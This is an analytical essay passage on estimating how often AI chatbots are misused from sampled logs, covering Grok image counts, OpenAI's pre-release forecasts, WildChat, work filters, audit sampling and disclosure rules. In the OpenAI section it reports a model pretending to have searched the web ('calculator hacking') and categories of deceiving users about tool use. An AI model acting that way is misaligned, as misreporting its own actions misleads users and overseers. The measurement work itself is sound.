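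Allowing for correlation between the ratings raised coverage to about 90% in the balanced dataset. But this version still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly when the judge's J was below 0.2, and its prevalence estimates in those settings were off by an average of 34 percentage points. Labelling a tenth of the records by hand helped far more than extra machine ratings could. Where J was positive, it cut the average error in prevalence from 12.2 points to 2.7, although the researchers chose those records partly by their true labels, so these figures overstate the benefit. Zhang and Martinez recommend PPI or DSL when a random human-labelled sample is available and the goal is only an overall rate, because both rely on the sampling design rather than on assumptions about the machine's errors.

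### When reviewers find no cases

A random sample with no cases in it still leaves room for a substantial rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n random records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three, and it gives an upper 95% confidence limit.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied how often Ash, a mental-health chatbot, failed to offer crisis resources to someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. Several of them work for the company that makes Ash. In their main audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians read only those that an AI judge had flagged and Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They confirmed a risk in 80 and found three in which Ash had offered no crisis resources. The audit had verification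 bias because no clinician read the conversations that the judge had not flagged.

The researchers therefore also drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random, and clinicians reviewed them without seeing the machine labels. Six involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate.

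That limit is a share of all conversations, most of which involved no risk. For the six that did, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. The 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity is also wide, from 54% to 100%. The users had agreed to share their data for research, so the results may not apply to users who hadn't.

A limit of 0.5% is higher than the total prevalence of misuse in the invented month. A uniform sample of 600 conversations from that month would contain no misuse about one time in six. To bring the upper limit below 0.1%, reviewers would have to find no misuse in about 3,000 random conversations, and they would have to recognize misuse reliably. If they caught only 90% of cases, the limit from 600 conversations would rise from 0.5% to 0.56%.

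The rule of three can also show that an interval is too narrow. When the invented log contains no unflagged misuse, the interval is based on a standard error of only 73 cases, but the rule allows up to 3/5,000 of the unflagged conversations to be misuse, or 588 cases. The interval in the police study has a similar problem. Relins and Birks found no missed substance misuse in the 166 segments that the model had labelled as having no evidence of it. They calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling the reviewed segments, and resampling 166 segments without a missed case can never produce one. Even if those segments had been a random sample, the rule of three would allow missed cases in up to 1.8% of the segments with that label, which is large compared with an adjusted estimate of 5.0%.

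## How far apart are estimates from differently drawn samples?

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Several groups then estimated what share of its images were sexualized, with results ranging from 41% to 85%. Sampling error explains very little of that spread, because the samples behind the main estimates were large.

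The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 12,995 sexualized images (65%) in a sample of 20,000 Grok images. Its results table, shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, scales this up to 3,002,712 sexualized images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of a different set of 20,000 images.

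| | The Center | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January | 31 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million | No total given |
| Images labelled | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1–7 January | 20,000 |
| Selection | Random | Not stated | No content filter, "not exhaustive" |
| What counted | Sexualized adults or children | Sexualized women | Anyone in minimal attire |
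| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

### The Center's sample

According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center drew its 20,000 images at random from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly, and labelled them using AI and manual review. The results table implies a total of about 4.62 million, so each sampled image has a weight of 231. The estimated share of sexualized images is 65%, with a 95% interval for sampling error of plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images.

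Labelling adds more uncertainty than sampling does. The Center's AI labelling had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of marked images that are sexualized. The ratio of marked images to sexualized images equals sensitivity divided by precision. An F1 of 95% could mean perfect sensitivity and 90.5% precision, which would make the count 10.5% too high, or 90.5% sensitivity and perfect precision, which would make it 9.5% too low. If the score holds for this sample and the manual review didn't correct the errors, the true total could be from 2.7 to 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling error.

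### From 65% to 41%

The different dates explain little of the gap between the Center's estimate and The Times's. The Center's period starts two days earlier, before the surge in requests. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge. Even if Grok had posted all of them on 29 and 30 December and all had been sexualized, including them would have raised The Times's 41% only to about 45%.

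Counting only women makes a bigger difference. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same proportion held in the Center's sample, about 53% of its images, or 2.4 million, would be sexualized images of women. That would account for half of the 24-point gap. According to the news app Newswav, the Center reported almost two million images of women, or at most 43% of the total, which would account for nearly all of the gap. But the Center's results table has no separate row for women, so this figure may be The Times's 1.8 million, misattributed to the Center.

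The rest of the gap probably comes from definitions and labelling. The Center counted anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and the second might have excluded women in ordinary swimsuits. The Times also counted an image only if it passed both models. If each model correctly passed 90% of the images it should have, and their errors were unrelated, the two together would pass 81%. A true share of 51% would then appear as 41%. Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which fits this explanation, but they give no error rates that could confirm it.

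A random sample of 525,000 images would have a margin of error of about 0.1 points, but The Times doesn't say how it chose its images. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected images from about 8,500 users without filtering by content, but also doesn't say which other images the search could have returned. If sexualized images were twice as likely as others to be collected (a selection ratio of 2), the true share would be 36% instead of 53%. If they were half as likely, it would be 69%. A modest imbalance in either direction could therefore make Bouchaud's figure agree with The Times or with the Center.

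Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, put the sexualized share at 85%. That is 20 points above the Center's figure, a gap far too large for the Center's sampling error to explain. A Trinity College analysis sampled about 500 posts. If those posts had been drawn at random, the margin of error would have been at most 4.4 points, small enough to distinguish 41% from 65%. The sample would still have been too small to reliably estimate the share of images showing children, since at the Center's rate only two or three of 500 images would show them.

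The sampling period matters much more once it includes X's restrictions. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. By then X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, so both the users and the safeguards may have changed. An estimate for all of January would have mixed two very different periods.

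### Images of children

The Center found 101 sexualized images of children, 0.5% of its sample, and estimated a total of 23,338. The relative sampling error is much larger here because it depends mostly on the number of cases found. The 95% interval for a count of 101 is about 82 to 123, and multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. This range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age or in deciding what was sexualized.

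Bouchaud's sample was the same size but contained far fewer such images. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked those images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, the Center's 4.62 million images would include about 6,900 of this kind, with a sampling range of 4,700 to 9,900.

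The two ranges don't overlap, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. Bouchaud's period was mostly before the surge, and the Center's definition included sexual poses as well as clothing. Bouchaud's review also had a form of verification bias, because it covered only images that Gemini had marked as showing someone young. If Gemini classified a 15-year-old as an adult, nobody would have corrected the error.

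The date of collection can also change the count. Engadget reports that by 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. If no other posts had been removed, a sample of the posts still up that day would have given an estimate of about 6,800 such images instead of 23,338. User reports and moderation make some images disappear sooner than others, much as retention rules change which conversations stay in a usage log.

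### Consent and private images

None of these figures measures how common non-consensual images are. The Center didn't look at the prompts, so its count includes both altered photographs of real people and images that Grok generated from text alone. SpaceDaily notes that the Center's report gives no number for images made without consent. A picture of an imaginary adult in a bikini counts towards the 65%, even though it may not have broken any rule.

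The estimates also cover only what Grok posted on X. Its separate app and website let people generate images in private, and X's restrictions didn't apply there. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This suggests that the private images were more explicit than the public ones, but AI Forensics doesn't say how it selected the conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such images were.

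Private images had no chance of entering the Center's sample. If the app and website had produced as many images as Grok posted on X, the Center's 65% would put the sexualized share of all Grok's images anywhere from 32%, if none of the private images were sexualized, to 82%, if all of them were.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has tested estimates from different samples against actual production rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They sample user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the model's release, they run the same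 grader on real traffic and compare the rates.

They measure error as a ratio, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate is 20 is off by a factor of 2, as is a forecast of 20 when the actual rate is 10. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent production traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from volunteers. Errors of these sizes would turn the invented month's 0.298% into 0.17% or 0.52% with production traffic, and into 0.12% or 0.73% with WildChat. The raw share of misuse in the invented log is about 17 times too high.

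The difference between 1.75 and 2.44 reflects more than the use of volunteers. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, while the production traffic dates from August 2025 to March 2026. The sampling units also differ. The researchers sampled production traffic uniformly by user message, so longer conversations were more likely to be selected. For WildChat, they drew 100,000 conversations at random and regenerated only the last reply in each.

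Chance also matters more for rare categories. If the true rate is 4 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain at most one case about 9% of the time. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count to avoid zeros, so their forecast from such a sample would be too low by a factor of at least 2.7, even if the sample were drawn from the traffic without bias.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which have nothing to do with the choice of conversations. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Without the differences between the simulation and the product, their largest error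 for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simpler forecast was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was not better on average. But the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

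In the median category, the rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models. Two accurate estimates from the same product could therefore differ because they covered different weeks.

### What the production check leaves out

The production rates in this comparison are estimates for only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues include only conversations with OpenAI's "Thinking" models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, and Codex (OpenAI's programming tool).

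The forecasts from production traffic and the rates used to check them exclude the same kinds of chats. The average error, a factor of 1.75, therefore shows how well one filtered sample predicts another. If people who misuse ChatGPT prefer temporary chats, which are excluded, the forecasts and the rates could both be far too low and still agree.

The study also measures what the model did rather than what users tried to do. Some of its categories, such as deceiving users about tool use, involve no misuse. Others cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, but a reply counts only if it contains that content, so refused requests don't raise the rate.

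The rate of hateful content was 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. These rates depend on both how often users ask for hateful content and how often the model complies, so they don't show that user misuse tripled, halved and then doubled within months. If 1,000 in every 100,000 messages ask for hateful content, a model that complies with 1% of them produces 10 cases and one that complies with 4% produces 40. Estimating misuse would require labelling requests as well as replies.

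### When the sample favours bad replies

OpenAI also tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. Choosing prompts by their results is a much more extreme form of selection than WildChat's. The figures for GPT-5.4 show how far its unsafe rates on these prompts are from its rates in production.

| Category | Production, per 100,000 replies | Simulation forecast, per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts, per 100,000 |
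|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 6,700 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 5,700 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 16,900 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0 |

The Challenging Prompts rate is about 61 times the production rate for sexual content, 146 times for hate and over 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, the Challenging Prompts rate is zero, although such replies did occur in production. No single correction factor could therefore convert the Challenging Prompts rates into prevalences. The ranking of the categories also differs, since violence is the most common of the four on Challenging Prompts but the second rarest in production.

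OpenAI doesn't use these prompts to estimate prevalence directly. For the comparison, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate relationship for each category between earlier models' scores on the prompts and their production rates. The simulation was still more accurate in 6 of the 9 categories. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

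### WildChat as a substitute for production logs

Estimates from WildChat were much more accurate than those from a collection of prompts chosen for being difficult. In most categories, the average error was below a factor of 3, and the estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. Someone without access to production traffic could use them to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to detect that a rate has doubled.

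Outsiders also have less information for labelling. OpenAI's graders could read a model's private reasoning when checking for misaligned behaviour, such as deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. All the tests used OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so WildChat might be a poorer guide to Claude or Gemini.

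These results concern model replies. Estimates of user misuse from WildChat also depend on which release the analyst downloads. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a later version with 3.20 million conversations, from which WildChat's creators had removed 1.54 million toxic ones. Toxic conversations made up about 32% of the full collection, and an analyst who estimated misuse from the reduced version would miss nearly all of them.

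That 32% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rate of 0.11% for sexual content, because it is a share of conversations rather than replies, and a conversation may be labeled toxic for what the user wrote even if the model refused. Still, a collection with so many toxic conversations probably attracted unusual users or unusual uses.

The same paper reports many repeated prompts. A filter for shared seven-word sequences removed about three-quarters of the English conversations that remained after earlier steps. Counting only distinct prompts could therefore change an estimate considerably.

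WildChat is also poorly suited to estimating misuse per account. Nearly 95% of its users have only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), so the dataset can rarely show someone trying slight variations of a forbidden request over several days.

Other public collections avoid some of these problems but have different ones. *ShareChat* (2025) warns of observer bias, since people who agree to share their data before they start chatting may behave differently. It instead uses conversations that people later made public through a link. But someone who used a conversation to plan a fraud is unlikely to share it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats ShareChat as evidence about conversations that users chose to publish, not about ordinary private use.

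Newer data would remove one of WildChat's weaknesses. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, but they come from a panel of American volunteers, so the selection problem remains. The project's website also publishes totals but no conversations, so outsiders can't label them for misuse or rerun them with a new model.

### The AI Observatory and a filter for work

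A filter can change an estimate even when the sample stays the same. The AI Observatory is a project by Anka Reuel, Shayne Longpre and other researchers to provide evidence about AI use that doesn't come from AI companies. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines seven existing datasets, with 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

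Anthropic's work filter excludes 48% of these conversations, and the excluded ones contain disproportionate amounts of harassment, hate, sexual content and discussion of illicit subjects, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). This comparison is cleaner than the ones for Grok or ChatGPT because the filtered and unfiltered samples come from the same set of conversations and the same period, and differ only in how the population is defined.

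The effect on a misuse estimate depends on how much more common misuse is among the excluded conversations. If it is k times as common there as in the rest, then

prevalence in all conversations = (0.52 + 0.48k) × prevalence after filtering

If k is 1, filtering makes no difference. If k is 5, the true prevalence is 2.92 times the filtered one, so the invented month's 0.298% would appear as 0.10%. If k is 10, it would appear as 0.056%. Knowing that the filter removes 48% of conversations isn't enough to correct the estimate, because k could still have any value.

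The filter might remove a smaller share of Claude's traffic. Anthropic says public datasets lean towards casual use, and in the Observatory's data people used Anthropic's models for coding more than they used other models for it. The 48% also depends on how many conversations each of the seven datasets contributed, which needn't reflect anyone's actual traffic. The figure is good evidence that a work filter can discard a large part of what matters for misuse, but it is not an estimate of how much Anthropic's reports leave out.

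Some subjects seem to be missing from company reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content, although other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it. The companies may have included those conversations in a broad category such as content creation. If so, the conversations still count towards the total, and more detailed categories would make them visible.

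## What should a provider record, and which method suits which log?

A provider can make a log usable for design-based inference by keeping about a page of notes on how it drew the sample. The table lists the minimum to record and an error that each item prevents. The examples use the invented month, where true prevalence is 0.298%.

| Item | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
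| Frame | Products, dates, eligibility and retention rules, number of records | Nobody knows which population the percentage describes |
| Exclusions | Each kind of traffic left out, why, and its share of the total | If 40% is missing, total prevalence could be anything from 0.18% to 40.2%, and the analyst can't even calculate that range |
| Groups and rates | For every route into the log, the number of records available and the number drawn | An estimate of 5.05% if the analyst uses the raw share, or 0.69% if user reports are an unrecorded route |
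| Score | Classifier version, threshold, and the score of each sampled record | A retuned classifier makes an 8% rise in misuse look like a 64% rise |
| Unit | Whether the draw picked conversations, messages or accounts, and which account each record came from | An estimate of 0.59% if the provider drew replies and misuse conversations are twice as long as others |
| Label rule | Policy version, who or what applied it, and error rates from a random check | An estimate of 1.27% if the labeller wrongly marks 1% of ordinary conversations |
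| Removals | Number of records taken out after the draw, by group, label and reason | An estimate of 0.098% if the provider took out all the flagged misuse |

The provider should record these things when it draws the sample. It could perhaps recover the size of the frame later from billing data, and the label rule from an old policy document. But once it has deleted the ordinary conversations and replaced the classifier, nobody can work out what score an unsampled conversation would have had. Pinterest avoids this problem by storing each day's sampling threshold, which takes almost no effort. If the rule changes mid-month, the provider should treat the two parts of the month as separate groups.

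### What an audit sample adds

If a log has no such notes, the provider can draw a new random sample with known inclusion probabilities, called an audit sample, and have reviewers label it under a written rule. Even a small audit can remove the largest uncertainties. The invented log is equally consistent with misuse rates of 0.298% and 5.05% for the month. A uniform audit of 300 conversations would contain about one case of misuse at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher rate.

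Measuring prevalence precisely takes far more labels, and it matters how the provider divides them between groups. Neyman's 1934 paper gave a rule for this. The number of records drawn from group h should be proportional to

Nₕ √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

where Nₕ is the number of conversations in the group and pₕ its misuse rate. With 10,000 labels, the options for the invented month are as follows.

| Allocation | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (cases) |
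|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | About 200 | About 9,800 | 542 |
| Half and half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 443 |
| Neyman's | 1,623 | 8,377 | 366 |

A uniform sample would need about 21,700 conversations to be as precise as Neyman's allocation. That allocation over-samples flagged conversations, but much less than the even split does, because a small error in the estimated misuse rate for unflagged conversations applies to all 980,000 of them.

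Neyman's rule depends on the misuse rates, which the audit is meant to find. The provider has to guess them, probably from earlier labels, but the guess needn't be accurate. If it put the unflagged rate at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the standard error would be 402, still lower than with the half-and-half split. A guess of zero would give unflagged conversations no chance of selection, so the provider should set a minimum for every group. The provider might still prefer the half-and-half split because that sample contains 505 cases of misuse to study, compared with about 171 in Neyman's.

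An audit can also test whether sampling was ignorable, which isn't possible from the log alone. In the version of the log with unrecorded user reports, 25 of the 5,000 unflagged records are misuse. An audit with Neyman's allocation would find about 8 cases in 8,377 unflagged ones. If the two rates were equal, a gap that large in this direction would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The analyst would know that something other than the flag had affected selection, but not what it was.

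### Correcting older logs with an audit

If the audit covers the same month as the log, it gives the prevalence directly. It can also help with earlier months that the provider can no longer audit because it has deleted most of the conversations. Dividing the odds of misuse in the log by the odds in the audit gives the selection ratio:

ρ̂ = (505/9,495) / (2,980/997,020) ≈ 17.8

With Neyman's allocation, the 95% interval for ρ is about 14 to 23. Suppose an earlier log, drawn by the same rule, had a raw share of 4.0%. Dividing its odds by the estimated ρ of 17.8 gives a prevalence of 0.23%. The uncertainty in ρ alone gives a range of 0.18% to 0.30%. Without the audit, a probability limit of 49 would have put the prevalence between 0.08% and 67%.

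The estimate of ρ becomes outdated when the classifier, the sampling rule or the kind of misuse changes. A change in traffic can also make it outdated, even if those three stay the same. The invented provider always draws 5,000 records from each group. Suppose it launches a product that doubles unflagged traffic without changing that traffic's 0.1% misuse rate or adding flagged conversations. The log would look the same, but ρ would now be 26.5. An analyst who still used 17.8 would report a prevalence of 0.298% when the true figure was 0.20%.

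Estimating separate ratios for flagged and unflagged records would avoid that error. Both ratios are 1 in the invented log, and doubling the traffic leaves them at 1, so the analyst would need only the new traffic counts. Separate ratios still can't reveal a new kind of misuse that users report less often or reviewers find less suspicious. A provider should therefore repeat the audit on a schedule and after every change it knows about.

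### Counting the log and sampling the rest

Kim and Tam (2020), in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*, make better use of a log that covers the same period as the audit. They treat the log as a part of the population that the analyst has already counted, so only the rest needs estimating:

T̂ = T_b + (N − N_b) × p̂_c

T_b is the number of misuse cases in the log, N_b is the number of records in it, N is the size of the population, and p̂_c is the weighted share of misuse among audit records that are not in the log.

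A uniform audit of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 already in the invented log. Of the other 9,900, about 0.25% would be misuse, so the estimate is 505 + 990,000 × 0.25% = 2,980. This calculation doesn't use the log's selection probabilities, and Kim and Tam don't assume that selection into the log was ignorable. With the unrecorded user reports, the log has 525 cases and the rest of the traffic has 2,455, which again add up to 2,980. Poststratification gave an estimate more than twice as large.

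The variance, compared with using the audit alone, is

(1 − W_b) × S_c²/S²

where W_b is the log's share of the population, and S_c² and S² are the variances of the labels outside the log and in the whole population. If misuse were equally common inside and outside the log, a log with 1% of traffic would reduce the variance by only 1%. The invented log reduces it by 17%, because it holds 17% of all misuse. The standard error falls from 542 cases to 494, as if the audit had about 2,000 more records.

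That justifies labelling a log only if log labels are cheap enough relative to audit labels. Under Kim and Tam's cost condition, a log label must cost less than about 1% as much as an audit label when misuse is about equally variable inside and outside the log. When misuse is as concentrated as it is in the invented log, the limit rises to a fifth. Many providers already review suspicious conversations to enforce their rules, so those labels add nothing to the audit's cost.

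The method suits a provider that reviews every flagged conversation and no others especially well. Those reviews alone miss the 980 unflagged cases. If the provider adds a uniform audit of 10,000 conversations, the count of 2,000 flagged cases is known and the standard error is about 311. If the provider were paying for all 30,000 labels from scratch, Neyman's allocation would reduce the standard error to 207.

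Errors in the log's labels can be corrected if the audit records that are also in the log carry both the log's label and the correct one. The machine labeller from the previous examples would mark about 550 records in the log as misuse instead of 505. Correcting this with the roughly 100 shared records would raise the standard error only from 494 to about 507. Any errors in the audit's own labels would need a separate correction.

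The analyst also needs conversation identifiers to tell which audit records are in the log. Ignoring the overlap and applying the audit's overall rate of 0.298% to the 990,000 remaining conversations would count some cases twice and give an estimate of 3,455 cases. If there are no identifiers, Kim and Tam propose guessing membership from other shared fields, but for a usage log it would usually be safer to use the labelled audit alone and accept the larger standard error.

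*Methods for Combining Probability and Nonprobability Samples Under Unknown Overlaps*, by Savitsky, Williams and colleagues (2022), addresses a harder case, in which the analyst can't link the shared records and has to estimate the log's inclusion probabilities. The method doesn't require the log and the reference sample to be separate or independent. It also avoids probabilities above 1, which the simpler formula that Elliott and Valliant use can produce. For example, if the provider had logged all 20,000 flagged conversations and a 1% reference sample contained 180 of them instead of the expected 200, that formula would give 0.01 × 20,000/180, or 1.11. But Savitsky and colleagues note that the log's probabilities are undefined for any kind of record that one of the two frames doesn't cover at all, so their method can't recover traffic that the provider never retains.

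### Choosing a method

If a reference sample has no misuse labels, an analyst can use mass imputation, which means using the log to predict a label for every reference record. *Integration of data from probability surveys and big found data* (2021) describes this method for outcomes that appear only in the larger, non-random data set. For the invented log, it gives 0.298%, the same as poststratification. *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020) reviews mass imputation alongside calibration weighting, inverse probability weighting and doubly robust methods. All of these need ignorable sampling when the reference sample is unlabelled.

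| What the analyst knows | Method | Claim it supports | Result for the invented log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probabilities of the sampled records, at least relative to one another | Weighting | Prevalence in the frame, with a margin of error | 0.298% (0.21%–0.38%) |
| Which records of a labelled uniform audit of 10,000 are in the log | Kim and Tam's | Same, even if the log's sampling was informative | 0.298% (0.20%–0.39%) |
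| Selection variables and their population counts, or an unlabelled reference sample | Poststratification, pseudo-weights, mass imputation or doubly robust estimation | Prevalence in the frame, if sampling was ignorable | 0.298% |
| Selection variables, but no population counts | Shares within each group | Misuse rates by group, if sampling was ignorable | 10% of flagged, 0.1% of unflagged |
| Only a limit on γ (here 49) | Bounds | A range for prevalence | 0.11%–72%, or 0.11%–5.05% if misuse was not under-sampled |
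| Only that ρ was the same in two months | Ratio of the odds | Proportional change | Odds up by a factor of 1.64 |
| Nothing | Counting | A minimum number of cases | At least 505 |

An analyst can combine rows, which is usually wise for a log in the third row because the analyst can't tell from the log alone whether sampling was ignorable. A sensible report would give 0.298% as the estimate under ignorable sampling, along with the range of 0.10% to 1.2% that the same population counts allow when γ is 100. A reader who thinks user reports or reviewers' hunches influenced the log can then see how much that might change the estimate.

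For the last row, one correctly labelled case is enough to show that someone uses the system for a particular kind of fraud, however the case got into the log. But the count doesn't show whether the problem is growing or whether it is more common than at another company.

### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing logs, since people tell chatbots about their health, sex lives and employers' secrets. It is a much weaker objection to publishing how a log was sampled. The record for the invented log would be a few counts and rates, with no text from any conversation. Counts for very small groups could still identify someone, so the provider might merge those groups or show their rows only to an auditor.

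Researchers who need more than totals could work in what Nicholas calls a data clean room, a monitored environment where they can analyse the data without seeing individual records. Alternatively, the company could add statistical noise or run the researchers' queries itself. Nicholas cites precedents such as American drug companies sharing clinical trial data and utilities sharing electricity usage data, but warned in 2024 that nobody had tested these methods on AI usage data. Anthropic's 2026 pilot has since shown that running queries for outsiders is practical, although the company controlled what it released.

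Auditing a sample also intrudes on users' privacy. If reviewers read a uniform sample of 10,000 conversations from the invented month, about 9,970 would be innocent. The provider could limit the intrusion by removing names first, labelling within the normal retention period, and then keeping only each record's group, weight and label. But nobody could then relabel the conversations if the policy changed or a labeller turned out to be unreliable.

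A second worry is that disclosure would help people misuse the system. This is a good reason to keep the classifier's threshold and signals secret, but weighting requires neither. The provider could call the groups A and B and publish only their relative sampling rates. Someone planning fraud would learn that reviewers see few of the conversations the classifier misses, which is easy to guess. Nobody can write a prompt that lowers its chance in a random draw. Anthropic's privacy analysis already assumes that an attacker knows the inclusion criteria.

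Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answer the concern about cost by arguing that companies can automate much of the labelling and already employ moderators who could do the rest. They concede that medical, legal and financial content needs experts, and that covering many languages is expensive. Labelling 10,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work, which is very little for a company with millions of users.

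The claim that a small sample is enough holds less well for very rare misuse. If prevalence were 0.01%, a uniform sample would need about 250,000 conversations to contain 25 cases and reduce the standard error to a fifth of the estimate. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take one person more than four years. A classifier that finds most of the misuse would considerably reduce the number of conversations to review, but for misuse that classifiers can't detect, the provider may only be able to estimate an upper limit on prevalence.

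Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Nicholas mentions researchers who spent about $300 to fine-tune a chatbot on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A competitor could profit from a large log, but not from a table of sampling rates.

Reputation is a harder problem, because a company that looks carefully for misuse and publishes what it finds may appear worse than one that barely looks. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that publishing nothing will eventually damage a company's reputation more than publishing bad figures. So far that pressure seems weak, since providers rarely publish a misuse rate together with its sampling rule. Voluntary reports can also become advertising. Nicholas describes Microsoft's 2024 transparency report as largely marketing language and statistics without context. A legal requirement that applied to every provider would deal with both problems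 better than appeals to individual companies, if it covered the sampling record as well as the misuse rate.

### What current rules require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, doesn't require transparency reports or incident reports to include prevalence figures or sampling records. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the transparency report for each new model must give its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

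Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized annual summary of them. These incidents involve, for example, deaths, injuries or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The summary would omit most fraud and harassment, and it would not include the total number of conversations, so no rate could be calculated from it.

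SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. The same rule would suit usage logs, because it would preserve the removals in the first table and let an auditor check them later.

The reported terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence don't include prevalence figures or sampling records either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.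 President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports no enforcement mechanism.

European law is less clear. Nicholas wrote in 2024 that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users to give researchers certain data on request. A sampling record could be useful to request, but this duty differs from a duty to publish a prevalence figure. It is also uncertain whether chatbots count as search engines under the Act, or whether their conversations are exempt from Article 40 as private communication.

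Narayanan and Kapoor found about a dozen transparency measures for foundation models in a draft of the EU AI Act, none of which concerned usage. Legislators later revised the Act, so this finding doesn't show what the final version or its code of practice requires.

The nearest opportunity may come from the auditors that the six American companies have promised to hire by 31 December 2026. An auditor with access to the traffic could draw an audit sample and check the sampling record. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
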